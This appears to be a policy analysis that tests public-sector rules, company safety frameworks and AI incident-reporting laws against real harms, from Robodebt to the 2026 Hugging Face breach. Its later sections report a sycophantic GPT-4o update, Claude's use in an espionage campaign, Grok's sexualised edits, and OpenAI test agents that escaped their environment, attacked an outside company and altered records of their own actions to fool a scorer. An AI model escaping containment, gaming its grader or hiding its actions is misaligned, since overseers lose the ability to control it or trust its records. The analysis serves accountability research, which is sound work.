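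The two definitions of risk agreed fairly well, giving the same result for 76 of the 104 systems that the researchers could classify under both frameworks. The main problem is therefore the requirement that a system be AI. Defenders of this requirement say that AI deserves special rules because it can act with some independence, change while in use and be hard to explain. Bello y Villarino and colleagues accept that this may justify extra attention to AI, but point out that most of the questions in such frameworks, such as those about poor data or unfair effects, apply just as well to simple software. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already covers federal decision systems whether or not they use AI, and a similar rule would have covered Robodebt.

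Rules that covered Robodebt would not have been enough. Its income averaging contradicted data that the departments already held, and tribunals had explained in their rulings what was wrong with it. If officials had been required to test the software, they would have found a problem they already had good reason to know about.

### Carney's thought experiment

Terry Carney, a specialist in social security law and a co-author of the New South Wales study, asks whether Australia's reforms since Robodebt would catch the next such scheme. Carney imagines a programme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, because a point of law finally ended Robodebt, and a second version that replaces the arithmetic with sophisticated machine learning. Carney doubts that either would have ended under the old system without a change of government, and then follows the new scheme through four stages.

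The first stage is finding out, because people can challenge a faulty automated system only if they know about it. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs for significant decisions, but not to explain how the programs work. Departments must also publish statements about their use of AI, though many do this poorly. The government rejected the Royal Commission's proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, which are likely to contain the crucial details of a savings measure.

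At the second stage, an individual asks for a review. The new Administrative Review Tribunal can publish important rulings, so the government can no longer keep its defeats out of public view by declining to appeal. But only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the old tribunal. People must still go through an internal review first, and the department allows itself 49 days for that. The reforms have done little to make the process less exhausting.

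The reforms go furthest at the third stage, which turns a single ruling into a correction for everyone affected. The tribunal's president can refer a systemic problem to ministers, department heads or a revived Administrative Review Council. A department has three months to report what it has done about a referral. At Robodebt's reported rate of 20,000 new debts a week, a scheme would issue about 260,000 more debts in that time.

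At the last stage, someone has to fix the scheme, but they may not. Carney gives recent examples of both outcomes. After a 2024 tribunal ruling about how the department had allocated earnings to fortnights, officials suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly, although the council declined to hold an inquiry. Another automated system had been unlawfully cancelling jobseekers' payments since April 2022. The tribunal did not detect it, and the department was late to pause it. In Britain, the government refused to rebuild its Universal Credit system after similar findings about irregular earnings, citing the cost.

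Carney calls the result "worrying" and concludes that the reforms are necessary but quite insufficient. This seems right for a future scheme, but a little too gloomy as a verdict on Robodebt. One debt in 2,000 works out at roughly 400 tribunal cases. That was far too few to provide a remedy for half a million people, but plenty for tribunal members to discover the fault, which they did. Publication and referral address the failure that came afterwards, when the rulings stayed private and the department ignored what they implied.

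The experiment is limited because Carney assigns no probabilities to the four stages and only loosely defines the imagined flaw. A plain mathematical error in a lawful scheme would be easier to catch than errors nobody can explain in a machine-learning model, yet both go through the same four stages.

### When existing law was already broken

Robodebt was unlawful from the start because social security law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight, and the agency had no proper evidence for debts calculated from average earnings. A new duty to "act lawfully when using automation" would have added to duties that officials were already failing to meet.

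Dutch law is a more mixed case. The data protection authority relied on existing privacy law for its investigation. European law also gives people the right to get information about fully automated decisions and to have a person intervene, but Amnesty International found the information duties too narrow and poorly enforced. Equality law gave weaker protection than it appeared to, because the government condemned racial profiling while allowing ethnicity as a risk factor in law enforcement. Administrative law failed altogether. Leiden University (2021) quotes the cabinet's admission that it had been "unable to prevent the rules being applied too strictly".

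Existing law did stop a different Dutch system, SyRI, which combined data from several agencies to score people for benefit and tax fraud. In February 2020 a court held that SyRI's secrecy violated the right to privacy, and the government shut it down two months later. Parliament had authorised it in 2014, about six years earlier.

A further duty adds little if it depends on the same officials obeying it, but it can add a good deal if it applies earlier, informs someone outside the organisation or lets an outsider stop the system. By that standard, the AI Act's database entry is worth more than its bias check. Carney favours an independent body that monitors and audits automated systems, and doubts that governments will test their savings measures openly in advance. Adding law also does not reliably resolve disputes faster. Carney notes that Australia's High Court settled a comparable dispute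 about unemployment benefits within months in 1977, before most of the modern review system existed, whereas Robodebt lasted more than three years under that system.

### The verdicts

The Dutch case needs two verdicts because the discrimination and the repayment demands had different causes. The forecast in the table assumes typical compliance, meaning that these governments would have followed the later rules about as well as they followed their existing duties.

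| Harm and rule | If fully obeyed | Forecast | Confidence in forecast | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch discrimination, EU AI Act | Prevented | Detected sooner | Low | Officials acting on what they found |
| Dutch repayment demands, EU AI Act | No effect for most families | No effect | Medium | Fixing the model leaves benefits law unchanged |
| Robodebt, EU AI Act | No effect | No effect | High | Scope: the software was not AI |
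| Robodebt, Australia's reforms | Detected sooner | Detected sooner | Low | The department acting on a referral |

The forecast for the Dutch discrimination depends on an outsider noticing the database entry and asking questions, because the tax authority had chosen nationality as an input and was unlikely to object to it. A clause in benefits law limiting each repayment demand to the amount in doubt would have been much simpler than anything in the AI Act and would have dealt with the demands better. It would also have protected the parents whom officials selected by hand.

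Australia's reforms could not have prevented Robodebt, because a tribunal reviews a debt only after the agency has raised it. Some applicants had won their cases by February 2017, so a published ruling and a referral that year could have ended the scheme well before the court did in November 2019. But a department with savings targets would have had to give up the savings. Its handling of the first 210 rulings is the best available evidence of how willing it would have been.

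## Company safety policies tested against chatbot harms and misuse

Testing the Dutch and Australian scandals meant supposing that later rules had applied years early. Company safety policies were usually public already, so the analyst can simply compare what the company promised with what it did, and record one of four findings:

- silent: nothing in the policy applied to the case;
- triggered and followed: a duty took effect, the company met it, and this reduced the harm;
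- triggered and not followed: a duty took effect and the company did not meet it;
- followed without effect: the company met its duty and the harm was no smaller.

"Silent" calls for a better text. "Triggered and not followed" calls for some way of holding the company to the text it already has.

### How the policies work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind go through roughly the same stages, from naming a risk to deciding on a release. OpenAI's version is the easiest to follow. It dates from April 2025, but Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a new version was on the way in August.

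OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Robodebt, at about A$2.4 billion, would fall below the financial threshold by a factor of about a hundred.

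For each risk, OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented new route. In biology, a High model meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without a human.

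Next, OpenAI evaluates the model with automated tests, using a version that rarely refuses so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. If the scores are inconclusive, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower tests, such as trials with outside experts.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that crosses its High threshold. If a model crosses the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires them during development, and it promises to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

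Finally, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to go ahead. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the decision can be made without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in a position to commit serious sabotage, and automated research. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions. They need explicit approval from the board and from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust only when their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose the same risk.

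Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise identifies capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. It covers cyberattacks, and the September 2025 version added harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still depends on internal judgement.

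### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) weakened or removed several commitments besides the pause commitment, which was the best-known loss. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the old and new texts. Anthropic no longer sets out safeguards for two capability levels ahead. It turned its promise of security strong enough to stop theft by state-level attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. It dropped its promise to make a positive case for safety once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with every reference to cyber operations. The safeguards already in place stayed. In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

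Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy but came to like it more. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy already had an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar safeguards. They would rather the company make a weaker promise honestly than a strong one it will not keep.

Anthropic (2026) also reported that it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick biology tests, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but these results don't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but stronger models are available by the time the trials finish. Williams and Freund add that when crossing a threshold would be expensive, a company has a motive to decide that its model has not crossed it. Analysts should therefore treat a company's report that no threshold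 applied as its opinion and look for the test results behind it.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday. By Sunday it had seen a problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

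OpenAI's account identifies no one who was harmed, so under a strict definition this would count as a near miss. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a model that encouraged rash decisions very probably harmed at least one of them.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and reinforcing the answers that score highly. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

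The company had run its usual checks before launch.

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery |
| A launch test for flattery | None existed |

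OpenAI gave more weight to good quantitative results than to a few experts' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, which are also one measure it uses in such trials. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so an analyst listing the safeguards should not count the trial as an independent check.

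The Preparedness Framework did not cover the chatbot's flattery. Flattery was not a tracked risk, and no plausible estimate of the damage reaches the threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The framework also covers small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability, and agreeing with people does not make a model more capable.

Ten days before the update, OpenAI had narrowed the framework by removing persuasion from the tracked categories. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Keeping the persuasion category would probably have had no effect on the update, because the category concerned a model's power to change people's minds, and a flattering model mostly confirms what they already think.

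OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The finding for the Model Spec is "triggered and not followed", though OpenAI did not knowingly ignore it. Nobody had turned its guidance on sycophancy into a test that could stop a launch.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good. For that promise to have prevented the April release, someone would have had to follow up a vague complaint and find that flattery was the cause, which might have had an even chance. OpenAI would then have had to delay the launch, which had perhaps a 60 per cent chance. Together, these estimates give the promise about a 30 per cent chance of preventing the release, so "no effect" remains the most likely verdict, with low confidence. A specific test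 for flattery would have been much more likely to prevent the release, but OpenAI added one because it had just learned from the incident that it needed one.

The promise also risks false alarms. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. If testers had felt slightly uneasy about each of them, acting on that unease would have delayed several harmless updates to stop a bad one.

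### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, during which it banned accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Outside security researchers complained that the company had published few technical details, so most of this account relies on Anthropic's own statements.

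The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time (May 2025) had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyberattacks. It put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that might later need stronger safeguards. The entry described an ability to automate sophisticated attacks, including large, hard-to-detect intrusions into networks, which is close to what happened. But it required Anthropic only to consult experts, run some tests before or after release, and consider restricting access.

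The policy did apply in part. Anthropic's basic standard, which covered all models regardless of capability, required the company to enforce its usage rules and run automated detection of misuse. Anthropic did so and found the campaign, so the finding for this duty is "triggered and followed". The verdict is "detected sooner" rather than "prevented" because the attackers had already broken into some networks before Anthropic banned them.

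Confidence in that verdict should be medium at best. The comparison is with a world without the policy, and even then a company selling access to a powerful model would have commercial and legal reasons to look for hackers. The detection certainly helped, but it is much less clear how much of it the policy caused.

A stricter policy could have required Anthropic to treat hacking as it already treated biological weapons. To meet its own standard for those, the company had built software that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. But people defending a network ask many of the same questions as people attacking it, and the 2025 policy mentions defensive uses as a reason stronger safeguards might be unnecessary. Blocking would have hindered the attackers, but every defender it stopped would have been a false alarm, and defenders probably far outnumber attackers among paying customers.

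### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok made the edits and posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On 9 January, X limited the image tool in replies to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said it would block such edits of real people for all users.

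xAI had a safety policy, the Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It dealt with malicious use, chiefly help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and with loss of control over a model. Unusually, it set numerical limits: a model should answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests in testing, and lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. An outsider could check numbers like these, which is more than one can say for most such policies, but neither limit had anything to do with images. The framework was silent.

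A threshold for sexual images might not have stopped the release anyway. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development, and xAI is not among them. (The comparison may describe an earlier draft of xAI's policy.)

As with GPT-4o, a less prominent document did cover the case. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Those rules bind users, but they have little effect unless xAI enforces them, and here xAI's own product was making the pictures. The finding is "triggered and not followed" for the many images that fell within the ban. The ban also had a gap, because a picture of an adult in a bikini is arguably not pornographic.

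It is unusually easy to judge what would have happened if xAI had blocked these edits from the start. xAI was able to restrict them in mid-January, but did so only after about two weeks of public outrage. Reporters still found ways around the restrictions, so some images would have got through. Most of the harm still counts as "prevented", with high confidence if xAI had fully enforced its ban.

### Applying one company's policy to another's incident

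A bad result can come from a weak policy or from weak adherence to a decent one. One way to tell them apart is to test the same incident against another company's policy. If the result improves, the original policy was at fault. If every company's policy has the same gap, the whole industry is at fault. If the company's own policy already forbade what happened, the problem was adherence, and a better policy would not have helped much.

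**GPT-4o under Anthropic's policy.** Anthropic's April 2025 policy differed from the May version only in a passage about insider threats. It required a new assessment once six months of further training had accumulated since the last full one, even if no new model had appeared. GPT-4o was almost a year old, so unless OpenAI had fully assessed it in the previous six months, Anthropic's policy would have required full testing where OpenAI's did not. But the tests would have covered weapons and automated research. Anthropic had left out persuasion because it did not yet understand the risk well enough, and its policy did not mention flattery. The finding would have changed from "silent" to "followed without effect".

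OpenAI's policy covers the espionage campaign better because it has a cyber threshold. Under the policy, a model is rated High if it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the campaign, which is close to that threshold, though a company could argue that "start to finish" means all of it. OpenAI rated none of its own models High for cybersecurity until February 2026, so it might well have decided in 2025 that Claude fell short.

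If OpenAI's threshold had applied, it would have required safeguards before release, but only enough to reduce the risk of *severe* harm as OpenAI defines it. OpenAI accepts monitoring as a safeguard if it catches attackers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A handful of break-ins would fall far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that count as severe, so Anthropic's existing monitoring might have been enough. Tighter access might have deterred the group, but the most likely outcome is still that the break-ins would have been detected sooner.

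Like xAI's own framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have addressed the sexualised images made with Grok. OpenAI's ordinary launch review, however, includes safety tests that can block a release. These mostly concern direct harm by malicious users, which would include someone asking for a sexualised picture of a classmate. If xAI had fully complied with such a review, the tests would probably have caught the problem, because a tester would only have had to request such an image. But xAI may not have let a test result stop it. It had launched an image tool with a "spicy" mode in August 2025, and it carried on after reporters quickly got the tool to produce nudes of a celebrity.

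| Incident | Finding on the company's own safety policy | Borrowed policy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Silent | Anthropic's | Followed without effect | Gap shared by the industry |
| Espionage campaign | No threshold; detection duty followed | OpenAI's | Threshold arguably met; probably still "detected sooner" | Text, though a better one might have changed little |
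| Grok images | Silent; separate ban on use not enforced | OpenAI's, with its launch review | Prevented if obeyed, otherwise no effect | Adherence |

The swap is limited because companies write policies they expect to be able to follow, and another company may follow a borrowed policy less closely. Direct evidence about adherence would be better, but most of what exists is self-reported. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its policy, which includes a review of the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. It judged the risk minimal in each case. The current policy adds a roughly yearly outside review of whether Anthropic follows its procedures, but the review does not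 cover whether the procedures work.

### Is it fair to test these policies on ordinary harms?

The companies can reasonably object to these tests. OpenAI states that it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that other safety work deals with the rest. Anthropic likewise leaves lesser harms to its usage rules. On this view, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework should not be marked down for failing to prevent flattery, which it was not designed to address.

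There is also evidence that adding requirements to these policies can make them worse. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, but the company found that this led staff to put frequency ahead of quality, so it changed the interval to six months. If every change in a chatbot's tone triggered the full procedure, the staff who test for biological weapons risks would have less time for that work.

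The same company tests the model and decides whether to release it, whichever harm is at issue. OpenAI describes tests for catastrophic risks, tests of behaviour, expert sessions and user trials as parts of one launch process. In April 2025, the scores from that process were good but the experts were uneasy, and the company relied on the scores. A test for dangerous capabilities could easily lead to the same conflict, and the chief executive can overrule the advisory panel in that case too.

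Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, makes the related criticism that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. A similar problem arose with flattery, which OpenAI staff had discussed for some time. Nobody had made it a launch test, so the good test results didn't measure it. The framework would miss an unlisted catastrophic risk in the same way.

The GPT-4o case is reasonable evidence of how OpenAI weighs expert doubts against numbers, but it doesn't show that the company's biological weapons tests are bad. OpenAI says its review of general behaviour was less rigorous and less formal than its review of the tracked risks, so the failure happened in the weaker part of the process. Where a policy is "silent" on a harm, that should be recorded separately from a failure, unless the company had told the public that the policy covered the harm.

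OpenAI's Astra model is a fairer test, because a threshold for catastrophic risk did apply to it. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. In its April 2025 framework, the company commits to halting development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. To decide whether OpenAI complied, an analyst needs more than the announcement of the rating. The analyst also needs to know when OpenAI's tests first indicated a Critical rating, when it settled the safeguards, and what work the records show continued in between.

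### What the companies changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mainly changed its launch process. It promised to test for flattery, give more weight to expert testers, add a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and announce even small updates publicly. It did not make flattery a tracked risk. An analyst who looked only for a new version of the Preparedness Framework would miss these changes.

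OpenAI began revising its framework only when a catastrophic threshold was close. Constantin's report in August 2026 linked the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical level, and described new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, which is sensible because the old version never specified the safeguards for a Critical model. However, the company was therefore rewriting the rule just as it was about to apply, so the two versions are worth comparing closely.

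Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had expanded its detection and built better tools for flagging malicious use. Three months later it removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal in the new text and suggest that Anthropic may have concluded that such attacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If the same campaign happened today, the current policy would cover it even less than the old one did, although Anthropic's detection has probably improved.

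The policy that a state can enforce may also be a different document from the company's better-known one. Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as California's in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published an equivalent in May 2026 and says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks, so Anthropic's compliance framework has to cover them even though its Responsible Scaling Policy does not. An analyst who reads only the Responsible Scaling Policy could therefore record "silent" for a 2026 incident in which the company had a duty.

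xAI's main change was to restrict the product. The firmest new rule came from outside the company, in the EU's ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent, which began to apply eleven months after the Grok images appeared.

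## The 2026 Hugging Face breach tested against EU and US state law

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents were both in force that month, so an analyst can test them against what actually happened. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024. For those three, an analyst has to ask what would have happened if they had been in force.

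### The breach and its investigators

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to find the upper limit of their abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model being prepared for release, played a smaller part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Nobody had told either model to attack an outside company.

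The models ran as many separate agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages without permission and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 related events over five days, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, so this was an incident rather than a near miss.

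| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 8 to 13 July | The attack builds up, and agents break into Hugging Face's servers from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
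| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced the breach on 16 July. Forlini reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity, which is true of the later alert on 19 July.

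Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI for six days. Their terms covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the signs in May and OpenAI's discovery of the breach. (Forlini gives 7 to 13 July, which seems to be the period most of the transcripts covered.) Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage.

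There is good evidence of what the agents did, but much less of why OpenAI didn't stop them. OpenAI says the people who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. This matters a lot for any rule that relies on a company to report what its staff know.

### The critical safety incident in three state laws

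California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the breach against these categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the legal research group LawAI.

| Category | Did it happen? | What else the law requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
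| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights | No sign of it in OpenAI's account | Death or bodily injury | Not met |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes, a cyberattack without human oversight | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Not met |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes | Death or bodily injury | Not met |
| A model deceiving its developer | Disputed | Materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputed |

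The fourth category requires deception that is aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, occurs outside a test designed to elicit it, and involves increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found all three conditions uncertain.

On deception, they pointed out that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide it. That changed on 26 August, when METR and Redwood published their report. According to Forlini, the report found that the agents could already produce the test's answers before they attacked Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate, and they altered records of their own actions to help with this. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were guarding against, so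 the effort was pointless, but the law covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls and does not obviously require success. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that a scorer only grades a test and is neither a control nor a monitor.

The condition about evaluations is easier to meet, because OpenAI meant the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering only incidents "outside of an evaluation", which leaves out the words about what the evaluation was designed to elicit. An analyst relying on that summary would wrongly exclude the whole event.

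Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But OpenAI has publicly called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions no human directed. That would make it awkward for the company to tell a regulator that the event demonstrated no increase in risk.

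Reasonable estimates for the three conditions might be 0.7, 0.85 and 0.45, which multiply to a 27 per cent chance that the incident was reportable. In July, before the finding about altered records, the first estimate would have been nearer 0.5 and the overall chance 19 per cent. The incident was probably not reportable on either estimate, but that conclusion was less certain after the finding.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". He was relying on earlier evidence, since the METR and Redwood report came out sixteen days later. The office has also told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the law, but this breach differed from an ordinary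 cybersecurity incident in which outsiders break into an AI company.

A compulsory report would have changed very little. If the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, a report was due by 23 July under the New York and Illinois deadlines and by 4 August under California's. OpenAI had already told the public by 21 July. Arnold and Llerena add that the laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI voluntarily published far more. A report could have helped Hugging Face only if it had followed the signs in late May, when no outside company was known to be a victim and the event was even further from meeting the legal definition.

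The duty to follow a published safety framework was the part of SB 53 that could have prevented the breach. OpenAI had published its framework for such laws in May 2026. If OpenAI broke the framework, the finding is "triggered and not followed". If it followed the framework, the framework was too weak. The outside investigators had agreed not to look at the safeguards, so their report can't show whether OpenAI followed its framework. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation that might answer that question. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

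Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, notes that the state laws' main disclosure duties begin at deployment, but that the laws reach unreleased models indirectly, through assessments of the risks of internal use and, in Illinois, yearly audits. An Illinois auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its framework could have examined the questions that METR and Redwood had to leave alone, but the audits do not start until 2028.

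### Does Article 55 cover the breach?

OpenAI's most capable models count as posing systemic risk, so Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires the company to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether the breach was a serious incident and whether the Act applied to models still being tested.

The Act's definition of a serious incident fits Article 55 awkwardly because it refers to AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models. In the wording quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly causes one of the listed harms. Elsewhere the Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface or tools. Read literally, the reporting duty would never apply, because a model could not have a serious incident. A court would probably avoid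 that result, and the agents in this case were arguably systems anyway because they could run programs and use tools.

None of the listed harms clearly occurred:

- Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health.
- Hugging Face recovered, so there was no irreversible disruption, even if its platform counts as critical infrastructure.
- A breach of laws protecting fundamental rights is possible if the agents reached personal data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), written two days after OpenAI's disclosure, said this part of the assessment was still open.
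- The agents certainly interfered with Hugging Face's property, but the Act does not say how much harm is "serious". DLA Piper reports that companies have complained about such vague terms.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition somewhat. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a doctor acts on it, which the Commission considers reportable. The guidance concerns high-risk systems, but if the same reading holds for models, the harm would still be linked to OpenAI's models even with several agents and servers in between.

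The reporting duty is easier to establish under the Commission's reading, which extends the duty on these models to serious cybersecurity breaches, although the Act's definition does not mention them. The agents broke into an outside company and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which is a serious breach by almost any definition. Counting from 20 July, the five-day deadline in the voluntary Code of Practice made OpenAI's report due by 25 July. A court could still reject the Commission's reading, since neither guidance nor a voluntary code can add a new kind of harm to the statute.

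### The exemption for research

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done on a model before its provider places it on the market. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* quotes a similar exclusion from the definition of a general-purpose model, which covers models used for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank, concludes that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duty because Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. The lead model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies do their most demanding tests before release. Aviation closed the equivalent gap by having independent investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as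 on certified ones.

By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI did have to report this incident, because one of the models involved was about to be released. The title refers to luck because the duty might not have applied if the research model had acted alone, and it may not apply to the next incident.

Bastians and Herbosch have a good argument, but GPT-5.6 Sol's minor role weakens it. If only the harm done by that nearly released model counts, the incident consists only of a reproduced exploit and some copied test data, which is hard to call serious. If GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes the whole event count, OpenAI has to report damage done mostly by a model that the Act may not cover. The phrase "directly or indirectly" partly supports the wider reading, though it was written to connect a system to a harm,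 not one model to another.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents did end up in the real world, but OpenAI intended no such trial, so this exception fits their escape poorly.

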